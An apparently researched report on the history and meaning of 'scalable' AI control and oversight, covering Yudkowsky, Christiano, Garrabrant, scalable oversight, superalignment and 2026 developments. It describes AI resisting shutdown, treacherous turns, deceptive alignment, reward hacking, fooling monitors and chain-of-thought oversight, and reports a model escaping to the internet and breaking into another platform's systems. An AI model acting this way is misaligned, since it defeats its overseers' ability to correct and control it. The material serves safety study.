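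In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky treats keeping an AI off the Internet as a backstop, like the containment shell of a nuclear plant, which is built even though nobody plans for the core to melt down. He argues that designers should first assume every barrier will fail, and make the AI safe without them. They should then assume that this attempt has failed too, and build barriers that could hold against an AI with realistic abilities. Estimates of what the AI can do are useful at this second stage. What CeSIA calls control is therefore Yudkowsky's second line of defence.

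Yudkowsky describes how to follow the principle as a major open problem. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. The obvious repairs move this reason somewhere else:

- If the designers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it will want nobody to press the button.
- If they make it want people to press the button whenever they wish to, it will want them not to wish to.
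- If they make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the button, it will want to build a second AI to fetch the coffee.

Designers could also try to build an AI that never thinks about the button. This may be difficult too, because the button is part of the world and an AI that is good at explaining what it observes will tend to discover it.

### When one part outgrows another

The omnipotence test treats the AI as a single agent, but many proposals divide a system into parts that check each other. In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky wanted safety even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He thought this would be nice to have but pretty ambitious, and he wasn't convinced it mattered much. He reasoned that AI systems would be designing new AI systems, and he didn't expect massive differences in power to arise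 in normal operation without those systems noticing.

Christiano also anticipated a reply similar to the rocket example. If a design fails when the difference is large enough, why believe the real difference will be small enough? He didn't find this compelling when people can say fairly precisely how small the difference needs to be.

Yudkowsky replied that a system that becomes unsafe when part A gets much smarter than part B is badly designed. The system should detect that A is getting too far ahead, then limit A, suspend itself or fail safely in some other way. He asked what mechanism would keep Christiano's system safe if A were vastly more powerful. A third commenter pointed out that Christiano seemed to be calling that situation unlikely rather than safe.

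To make his case, Christiano would have to show that people know how large a difference in skill is safe and that the real difference stays below it. Suppose A writes software and B reviews it, and developers find that B catches nearly all of A's serious errors as long as A is no more than 1.5 times as skilled as B on some agreed scale. He would need evidence that the ratio stays within that limit even when A is improving fastest, and that someone would notice if it didn't.

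Yudkowsky would have to show that the detector works when A is pulling ahead. The detector is part of the system, so A might outgrow it too and learn to look weaker than it is. A detector that checks once an hour also assumes that A won't get far ahead within the hour, which is the sort of assumption his test is meant to expose. Developers could avoid this assumption by stopping A after each small improvement and checking it before letting it continue, but this would slow the work down.

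The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Yudkowsky's detector needs a threshold for how large a difference is too large, and Christiano thought people could often determine that threshold. They still disagree about whether to build the detector when a dangerous difference seems unlikely.

### Garrabrant's three kinds of robustness

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, named this property of a system's parts and distinguished it from two others. Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, wanted designs to survive changes in their capability, or at least to fail gracefully.

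A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI's power staying limited. Like Christiano, Garrabrant suggests testing this by imagining a perfect optimizer. Suppose a company wants its warehouse system to have staff inspect every parcel, and restricts the system so that the fastest way to ship goods happens to include an inspection. A more capable system might find a faster way that satisfies the restrictions and skips the inspection.

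Robustness to scaling down means the design doesn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. A weak AI can't do the work of a strong one, so Garrabrant asks only that it fail gracefully. His example of a design without this property is a system that predicts how people would judge its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. If its predictions are poor, it may pursue a goal that nobody has.

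A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. Suppose one part of a system suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Garrabrant wanted to explain these ideas, not to persuade anyone to require them. He accepted that people might decide to build an AI that isn't robust to scale, but thought they should at least realize they were doing so. He was very worried about plans without strong robustness. He thought AI was still near the bottom of an S-shaped capability curve, so large differences could eventually appear very quickly. He also thought robustness was so hard to achieve that people might have to rely on systems with little of it and be careful not to push them too far.

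The terms caught on among alignment researchers. In later reviews of the post, the commenter Buck wrote that he used them all the time, and habryka wrote that he had evaluated many proposals by asking how well they would survive scaling up.

### Safe when perfect, dangerous when nearly perfect

The approval predictor is robust to scaling up but not to scaling down. With perfect predictions, it does only what the predicted people would approve of. But if the predictions are imperfect, it may do much worse than its average error suggests, because errors can multiply when the system stacks many predicted people together. Suppose each prediction gives speed 5% more weight relative to caution in the judgment it passes to the next. One such error hardly matters, but after thirty, speed has more than four times the relative weight it should.

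Stacking predictions can cause trouble even if the system knows people well. Yudkowsky (2015) raised this problem for a system that predicts a person's answers to most questions instead of asking them. If the system only simulated the person's last 99 answers, the person may know nothing about those questions, and might answer the next one differently than if they had really answered all 99.

Even if its predictions are perfect, the predictor is safe only if people can judge what they are approving, which the party planner's client could not do.

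Garrabrant's example also shows that the omnipotence test can miss some dangers. An omniscient AI makes no prediction errors, so a designer who imagines one won't notice the harm such errors can cause. A scheme could pass the test and still hurt people at every level of capability that anyone reaches. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi summarized the check for scaling up as whether a scheme breaks in the limit of perfect performance, and the check for scaling down as whether it works only in that limit.

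### Would measurement be enough?

Another commenter on the post was less interested in scaling down, and saw no strong reason for concern if people can verify that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. This is a good answer when the test resembles the real work. Suppose a predictor needs to be right 99% of the time and is right 99.9% of the time about which purchases people would approve. People could reasonably let it do their shopping, but they would know much less about how well it predicts what they would think of a new constitution.

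*Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the London AI safety company Conjecture, defends the concept by using it differently. The author at first thought it was a criticism only of solutions that work in the limit, which nobody was close to having. The author later found it more useful for examining arguments of the form "this approach would be enough if we did it perfectly", by asking what happens if people do it less than perfectly.

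Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is one of the post's examples. Some researchers have argued that full interpretability would let us see everything an AI thinks and catch every problem in advance. Even if they are right, this tells us little about interpretability that is very good but incomplete. Researchers who understood 95% of a network's workings would still miss its plans to deceive them if those plans were in the other 5%. Conjecture concludes only that other work has to continue alongside interpretability research.

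The post's other example is the claim that an AI aligned with one person can work out how multiple AIs should serve multiple people. This might be true of an AI that has learned what its user would want after full reflection. But researchers seem likely to build an AI that follows instructions without killing anyone long before they build that one, and they may need a solution for multiple AIs in the meantime.

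A commenter objected that Garrabrant's concept was about an imperfect AI, while Conjecture's was about an imperfect method, and that it was hard to see how any method could work despite flaws in its implementation. The author agreed that the two concepts differed, but replied that arguments of this kind require an extremely ambitious version of the method, and that researchers have no good reason to be confident enough of achieving it to neglect everything else. Researchers can't settle this by measurement, because they have to choose what to work on before the finished method exists.

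Robustness to relative scale drew similar doubts. adamShimi, who commented on Garrabrant's post, didn't think it was as fundamental as the other two, seeing no general reason to expect big differences between parts, especially if developers train them in the same way. The commenter who favoured measurement was ambivalent, arguing that people can often measure the relative abilities of two parts and may have good theoretical reasons to expect them to stay close. That commenter's own scheme probably needed to assume only that one more training update doesn't make a model much better.

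Someone replied that this assumption may be too weak if the parts have different tasks. Suppose two copies of a model play a game in which one hides a flaw in a plan and the other looks for it. Even with the same size and training, the model could get better at hiding flaws faster than at finding them. Comparing the model before and after an update wouldn't reveal this if the comparison covered only one of these skills. The first commenter agreed that such games are the interesting case and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough.

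MIRI gives an example in which the parts differ even more. One part of an agent tries to form accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes too capable relative to the first, it may try to fool the first into believing that the agent is succeeding when it isn't. The risk depends on whether the second part can fool the first, which a general test of intelligence wouldn't necessarily show.

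Developers could measure something close to this in the game with flawed plans by planting flaws themselves and counting how many the checker finds. The result would overstate the checker's reliability, though, if the suggester could come up with subtler flaws than the developers can.

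## Scalable oversight and other uses of the word

Supervising a system that may be better at the task than its supervisor is now a research field of its own, called scalable oversight. But "scalable" doesn't mean quite the same thing in that phrase as in Christiano's 2015 post, and AI researchers use the word in at least four ways:

- Coverage: supervision is cheap enough to extend to as many cases as training or use requires.
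- Reach: a supervisor can reliably judge work that they couldn't judge unaided.
- Returns to computing: a safety method gives better results as developers spend more computing on it.
- Persistence: a control scheme works as well or better when the AI becomes more capable, with little added work.

Christiano uses "scalable" to mean persistence, and from here on this report does the same when the word appears on its own. A scheme can have one of these properties without the others. A teacher with 10,000 easy exam scripts to mark has a coverage problem. If she has only one script but can't read the language it's written in, she has a reach problem, and more time may not help her.

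### The cleaning robot

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues. The paper describes five practical problems that could lead to accidents with machine learning. In the scalable oversight problem, the designer knows what the system should do, or at least how to check its behavior, but checking takes too many resources to do often. Amodei and colleagues call this "scalable supervision" in their abstract.

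"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designer cares about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time for that after every training run, so the designer relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot trained on those checks might learn to hide the mess under a rug.

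Amodei and colleagues suggested letting the robot see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, while still judging it on all of them. In one version, which resembles Christiano's plan to review only the most informative decisions, the robot chooses which attempts a person inspects. It could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. It would also have a reason not to hide a mess under the rug, because doing so would make these easily checked signals less useful for predicting its true reward. The method succeeds if the robot learns almost as quickly and reliably from a few detailed inspections as it would from inspections of every attempt.

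This is a problem of coverage. The user may not have time to inspect the office, but Amodei and colleagues assume that an inspection would give the right answer. They also chose not to rely on scenarios involving superintelligence, which they thought could lead to needlessly speculative discussions.

### From expensive judgments to unreliable ones

Two years later, some of the same researchers were working on tasks where even a careful inspection might fail. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, distinguish tasks by what a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can only recognize success at others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For the hardest tasks they can do neither, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

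Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call tasks of this last type "beyond human scale". Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. People might be able to judge an economic policy by looking at growth several years later, but an AI system would learn very slowly from such feedback.

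In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues explicitly sought methods that would still work for agents with superhuman performance in many fields, and regarded anything less as a stopgap. They listed "economical" as a separate requirement, much as Christiano had separated competitive from scalable schemes in 2017.

By 2021, the change in meaning was explicit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had presented oversight as a problem of using limited feedback efficiently. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), it becomes a safety problem once AI reaches general intelligence, because people might then be unable to tell whether the AI is acting in their interest or deceiving them.

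*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that many later writers follow. It describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. A second description in the paper calls it the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that stays effective once they reach broadly human-level performance. The paper credits this description to Amodei and colleagues, whose own definition was about cost and didn't mention human-level performance.

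Reach and persistence are easy to confuse because both involve a very capable AI, but a supervisor can have reach today and lose it with the next model. For example, a nurse who uses a chatbot to answer difficult medical questions can catch some of its mistakes because she has knowledge about patients that it lacks. Together they do better than either would alone. If the next version has all her knowledge, she will no longer be able to catch its mistakes this way. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this kind of advantage partly explains the encouraging results Bowman and colleagues reported.

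Reach is also hard to verify. A supervisor who sees the AI do something that looks wrong may have caught a mistake or failed to understand a good decision. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of what the supervisor should do then. Overruling the AI whenever it looks wrong would limit it to decisions the supervisor already understands, and deferring to it would mean giving up supervision. Bowman and colleagues avoid this problem in experiments by having non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and having experts check the results afterwards, but there would be no such experts for a model that outperformed everyone.

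### Both meanings survive

The coverage sense never dropped out of use. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces scalable oversight to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what the AI does. The text of *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the term for supervising superhuman systems whose actions people don't fully understand, but a figure caption refers to supervision that is "limited or impractical", which would also describe the cleaning robot's busy owner. By contrast, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) mentions only supervisors who are less capable or knowledgeable than the model.

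The related phrase "scalable benchmarking" refers more to coverage. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) uses it for test sets labelled by language models instead of people. This saves a great deal of human work but doesn't guarantee that the labels are right in cases people would have found hard.

A claim of progress on scalable oversight could therefore mean that supervision has become cheaper or better, and the two require different work. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* separates three ways supervision can go wrong as tasks get harder: it may become more expensive, it may become noisier because experts disagree, or it may contain systematic errors that a clever model can learn to exploit. Anthropic considers systematic errors the most challenging case.

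### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The team had four years to solve the problem and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI argued that its existing methods depended on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so it concluded that those methods "will not scale to superintelligence".

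Superalignment is therefore a goal, and scalable oversight is one means to it. In OpenAI's plan, scalable oversight meant using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. The plan also included studying how models behave on tasks nobody can supervise, searching automatically for problems inside models, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests would catch them. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise treats scalable oversight as one technical route to superalignment.

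The rest of the plan was necessary because better judgment alone might not be enough. OpenAI noted that other assumptions could also fail, such as the assumption that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. A supervisor could judge every answer they see correctly and still miss that the model behaves differently when unsupervised.

OpenAI also used "scale" in two ways in one announcement. When it wrote that existing methods wouldn't scale, it meant that they wouldn't keep working as AI systems became more capable. It also planned to build an AI that could do alignment research and then use vast amounts of computing to scale its efforts, hoping that more computing would lead to more progress.

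The team later collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, and Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic. The term "superalignment" remained in use. On 10 September 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard published Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, prompted by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Singh describes superalignment as the challenge of keeping AI systems reliably supervised, steered and controlled when they are more capable than their supervisors.

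That definition is broader than OpenAI's original question because it includes control in CeSIA's narrow sense as well as alignment, and people might control a system that doesn't share their intentions. Singh quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that the company still had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, when less than a year was left in OpenAI's four-year timeline.

Singh also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Here "scaling" refers to the AI itself. A lab can be very good at scaling in this sense without having a scalable control scheme.

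### Safety that improves with computing

*The Sweet Lesson*, a 2025 post, takes its title from computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods able to use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The post argues that solutions to AI safety should therefore also improve with more computing power. For example, a developer could set one team of AI systems to attack its safeguards and another to defend them. Running the contest for longer should give a better estimate of a scheming model's chance of success.

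For this to work, the method must also be safe in the limit of unlimited computing. Under the proposal in *The Sweet Lesson*, theorists would study that limit and experimenters would check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions. Christiano's 2015 test also uses a limit, but he imagined an AI that was perfect at earning reward rather than a safety method with unlimited computing.

One reader replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback also improves with more computing power, at least until the proxy reward diverges from the true reward. A larger reward model reduces this divergence. The same extra computing power could therefore make results worse if developers use it to train the agent, or better if they use it to enlarge the reward model.

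Another reader asked what was new, since people already talked about scalable alignment. The answer was that scalable oversight means extending human-level oversight to systems beyond human level, which isn't necessarily the same as reliably turning computing power into alignment. Methods such as debate often improve with more computing power, but researchers had only implicitly hoped for this and hadn't required it.

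Extra computing can make an AI rater's scores more consistent without correcting their bias. For example, a rater's scores might vary randomly by about 10 points from one reading of an answer to the next, and the rater might also give polished answers 5 points too many. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the random variation to about 1 point but leaves the 5-point bias unchanged, so training will favour polish just as strongly as before.

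### Debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification

In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person decides who won. Irving and colleagues hope to extend the reach of oversight this way. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the judge can choose the right answer to questions they couldn't settle alone. To provide coverage, the researchers separately train a model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it decide most debates. In theory, longer debates can settle harder questions, so the method should also improve with more computing power.

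*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses "scalable" in yet another sense, to mean that the computation needed to argue honestly stays manageable. The original theory of debate assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. The paper describes debates that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 40, for example, 2^40 steps is about a trillion, while 40^3 is only 64,000.

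Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people first train an AI on a simple task using human feedback. That AI then helps them judge a more capable one on a harder task, and the process repeats. To judge a novel, for instance, a reader might use assistants that summarize the plot and assess how the characters develop. Each step should help people judge work they would struggle to judge alone, and oversight should keep working as systems improve because better assistants become available too. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors by one assistant will lead to larger errors in the next.

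Iterated amplification is the loop from Christiano's 2017 slides. An expert breaks a question into parts, copies of the current AI answer them, and the AI learns to give the combined answer by itself. The expert's team improves whenever the AI does, so Christiano and colleagues also aim for both reach and persistence. To reduce the expert's workload, they train a second model to imitate the expert, which helps with coverage.

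### A cheap rater that can't follow the hardest answers

A developer might use a fixed AI rater to approve or reject another model's answers. At a tenth of a cent per answer, rating a million answers would cost $1,000. Specialists at $50 an answer would cost $50 million, so the rater can clearly cover far more answers on the same budget.

The rater lacks reach. Suppose it correctly judges 99% of ordinary answers but can't follow the hardest ones, and does no better than chance on those. If 2% of the answers are that hard, the rater is right about 98% of the time overall, which looks excellent. Yet about half of its roughly 20,000 mistakes per million answers come from that 2%. The developer also most needs a rater for those answers, because people would struggle with them too.

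The rater's oversight also lacks persistence. A more capable model will attract harder questions, and if the share of very hard answers rises from 2% to 40%, the same rater's accuracy falls to about 79%. Training could make matters worse by teaching the model which wrong answers the rater tends to approve. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which an agent learned to exploit a frozen reward model, and its predicted score rose while its real score fell sharply.

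Whether more computing improves the rater's judgments depends on how the developer uses it. Repeated readings would help if the rater were merely inconsistent. They won't help it follow an argument that it always misunderstands, but giving it longer to reason or letting it run calculations might.

The developer could replace the rater whenever a better model came out. That scheme might last even though no particular rater does. But someone has to establish that each new rater is sound on the answers the old one could not judge reliably. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that an AI overseer without robust alignment may have hidden biases, or that more powerful models may exploit it. If nobody can check the new rater's verdicts on the hardest answers, the developer has moved the problem of reach from the model to the rater.

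Replacing raters could still be worthwhile in the short term. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

### The labels compared

Most of the labels refer to growth in an AI's capability, but they differ in how much growth they cover and in what must keep working as the AI becomes more capable.

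| Label | Who and when | What grows | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable control scheme | Christiano, 2015 | The AI's capability, through a stated kind of progress | Control and competitive performance, without new insights |
| Advanced-safe | Yudkowsky, around 2015 | The AI's intelligence, far beyond its developers' | Success, or a safe failure |
| Omnipotence test | Yudkowsky, by 2016 | The AI's knowledge and power, without limit | Harmlessness |
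| Scalable oversight (coverage) | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | The number of cases to evaluate | Behaviour that a full evaluation would approve |
| Aligned analog | Christiano, 2017 | The quality of the AI's ingredients | Alignment, at nearly the same efficiency |
| Robustness to scaling up | Garrabrant, 2018 | The AI's capability | Safe behaviour |
| Robustness to scaling down | Garrabrant, 2018 | The AI's shortfall from the capability its design assumes | A graceful failure |
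| Robustness to relative scale | Garrabrant, 2018 | The difference in capability between parts of a system | The checks that the parts provide on each other |
| Scalable agent alignment | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | The agent's performance, to superhuman levels | Behaviour that matches the user's intentions |
| Scalable oversight (reach and persistence) | Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | The model's ability, past human level | Reliable supervision |
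| Superalignment | OpenAI, 2023 | The AI's intelligence, far past human level | Obedience to human intent |
| Safety that scales with computing | *The Sweet Lesson*, 2025 | The computing spent on a safety method | Continued improvement towards a safe limit |

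## The case for making scalability a requirement, premise by premise

Christiano gave most of his reasons for demanding scalability in February 2017, when he separated it from security and competitiveness. Yudkowsky has since pressed a further reason, which Christiano accepts only in part. Together they make an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody can say in advance when a scheme that isn't scalable will break, and people who try tend to be too optimistic.
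2. AI may become more capable faster than people can replace the schemes that control it, above all if AI systems do much of the research.
3. Continual repair costs effort, and competition will squeeze that effort.
4. Some failures appear only above a threshold of capability, so tests on weaker systems give no warning of them.

Someone who accepts all four premises should expect a scheme that needs regular repair to fail eventually, probably when its owners have little time to fix it. Events in 2026 support parts of this argument and count against others.

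### Guessing when a scheme will break

It is usually easy to see that a scheme isn't scalable, but much harder to predict when it will fail as systems grow more capable. A hand-written reward for driving obviously leaves things out, for example, but nobody can calculate how skilled a car must become before it exploits what is missing. Christiano thinks that people facing such an unclear question tend to decide that things will probably be OK. He wants researchers to aim for scalable schemes partly because this leaves less room for wishful thinking. Other people can look for the flaw in an argument that a scheme is scalable, whereas a researcher who claims only that it will last another five years may offer no argument to check.

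Christiano offers no data on how often people are too optimistic, but there is a reason to expect it even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose developers can choose from ten schemes that would all fail at a capability of 100, and their estimates of the breaking point are typically off by 20 in either direction. They will choose the scheme with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that estimate will average about 131, so the developers will expect the scheme to survive well past the point where it fails.

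Forecasts about AI as a whole vary widely. Hubinger, whom Singh quotes, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

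These forecasts are about extinction, so they are weak evidence of how long a particular scheme will last. They suggest that experts can't yet agree on whether today's methods will keep working. But they don't show a general tendency towards optimism, because if Dalrymple is right now, he was far too pessimistic before.

In one case, developers could watch a scheme weaken. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and supervisors can read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls the idea behind this "appealingly scalable". If training rewards only the final result, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. As models improve by reasoning for longer, supervisors should have more to read.

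OpenAI's evaluations nevertheless indicate that it can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. Pachocki gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. The company noticed the decline while the method was still useful, which is better than we would expect from the first premise. But Pachocki doesn't say when the method will stop being good enough. Developers may be able to see that a scheme is weakening without being able to say how long it will keep working.

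### Capability growing faster than repairs

Repairs to a control scheme have to be ready before the scheme fails. Suppose a scheme works until the AI is four times as capable as it was when the scheme was introduced, and researchers need six months to develop a replacement. If capability doubles every six months, the scheme lasts a year and the replacement is ready with six months to spare. If capability doubles every two months, the scheme lasts only four months, and developers then have to stop for two months or run a system that they can't reliably control. They wouldn't need the replacement if the scheme were scalable.

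Christiano worried about this mainly because AI systems might come to do much of the research on AI. By one measure, they have started to. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it, so the figure depends on how accurate those ratings are. Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that progress at the current speed could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

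Other evidence suggests this hasn't happened yet. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and economists concluded in 2026 that the feedback loops aren't yet self-sustaining. Singh notes that no existing AI can improve itself repeatedly without human intervention.

The 26% figure is compatible with a modest effect on speed. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and Claude instantly finishes tasks that used to take 26% of the time. The remaining tasks still take 74% of the original time, so research is only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. But the effect would grow quickly if Claude's share kept rising, making research up to five times as fast at 80% and up to ten times as fast at 90%.

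Faster research could also speed up repairs. In the earlier example, if AI cut the time needed for a replacement from six months to three, developers could keep up even with capability doubling every two months. Pachocki gives this some support when he says that alignment progress has been closely tied to AI progress generally. Reasoning models, for instance, made chain-of-thought monitoring possible.

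However, he also says that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A program's speed is easier to measure than how well an AI would behave in a situation nobody has tested. AI researchers might therefore speed up work on capability more than work on control, and the second premise depends on the difference between the two.

Another reason Yudkowsky doubts that repairs will keep up is that he expects a sharp gain in capability to break many of a control scheme's assumptions at about the same time. A team that takes six months to repair each failure can keep up with one failure a year, but it would need two and a half years to repair five that appeared in the same month.

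His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, and for a long time human behaviour served that end fairly well. Then people quickly acquired a lot of technology, including contraception, and their behaviour began to serve that end less well in many ways at once. Yudkowsky expects some readers to object that training a network differs from natural selection, and replies that human evolution is the only known case in which such a process has produced general intelligence. A single case can show that this kind of failure is possible, but it's a poor guide to how often it happens.

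### Paying for repairs while rivals race ahead

Developers could also slow AI development until their repairs are ready. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. If developers are always willing to slow down, the second premise matters much less. The third premise is that competition will make them unwilling.

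In 2017 Christiano wrote that continuing investment in repairs would be acceptable if it was modest compared with investment in capabilities, but that people could easily be too optimistic about this too. If safer systems are less efficient, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. Governments could prevent this with regulation, though a country that held back its AI industry might fall behind a less careful country.

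In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture discussed how much would likely be invested in alignment. Christiano predicted 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. Alfour expected 1–5% and thought that after a small accident it would be hard to distinguish alignment spending from public relations spending. He worried less about the amount of money than about whether anyone could turn it into useful research.

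The repairs of 2026 give some idea of the expense and delay involved. OpenAI's monitoring inspects every token (roughly a word or part of a word) that a model produces while using tools, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. In August, it said that many training and testing jobs for its new model, Astra, remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

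If every new generation of models needed another layer of protection that raised the total cost by 20%, four layers would roughly double the cost of running a model, even though a single 20% increase seems manageable. A scalable scheme would avoid this accumulation, but if it doubled the cost from the first day, it would face the same competitive pressure. The third premise therefore supports scalability only in combination with competitiveness.

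On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models used a configuration error to get onto the internet. The company suspended training work for the rest of the month, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using a large stored collection of web pages instead. In September, an OpenAI security engineer had said this was difficult because training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments.

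Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that this kind of change would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI wasn't quite alone, because Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

Developers have also left themselves room to relax their safety requirements. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework that says the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. Industry leaders disagree about whether to slow down. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow development, while Jensen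 Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continuing rapidly.

So far, competition hasn't stopped OpenAI from paying for expensive repairs. But the company paid for them in the months after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when the spending was easiest to justify. A better test of the third premise would be what companies pay for after a year without a serious incident.

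### Failures that give no warning

The fourth premise comes mostly from Yudkowsky, who argued for it in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He is worried about the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it expects to defeat its programmers. He thinks researchers can't learn from that failure as they would from an ordinary one, because they may not survive it.

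He adds that if AIs become able to disguise their behaviour at about the point when the average alignment problem appears, half of all alignment problems would first show up in systems that can already hide them. Researchers could try to provoke these problems earlier, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict what the problems are, and their solutions would have to work on much more capable systems.

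This matters even if AI improves gradually, because gradual improvement can still cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the reward-button example, the chance that an attempt to manipulate the user would succeed could rise from 1% to 95% over several years. Honest work earns a reward 90% of the time, so the user would see only honest work until that chance passed 90%, when the learner would switch to manipulation.

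Christiano expects gradual change and thinks researchers can learn a lot from it. In the discussion with Alfour, he said that he mostly didn't imagine particular qualitative differences between existing AI systems and ones that could kill us. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, before it became catastrophic. He also gave a better than even chance of being able to study deceptive alignment in advance, if it turned out to be a problem. (A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later.)

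Christiano described an experiment that could safely reveal a sudden change. Researchers would train an AI in a setting where an overseer corrects it whenever it cheats, but where a sufficiently capable AI could disable the overseer. They would then try increasingly capable systems. If the weaker ones behaved well and a stronger one disabled the overseer without any failed attempts along the way, the researchers would have seen Yudkowsky's threshold in the laboratory. Christiano expected the leading AI companies to find this compelling, but Alfour doubted they would.

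Christiano acknowledged that this might not be enough. People might see the danger and still not know how large it was or how to fix it, in which case the result would lead to only a short delay. Deceptive alignment might appear without any such demonstration. Training might also teach systems to behave well only while their overseers are roughly human in ability, so that the failure came later. More generally, he advised looking for methods that have no particular reason to fail just when AI becomes dangerous.

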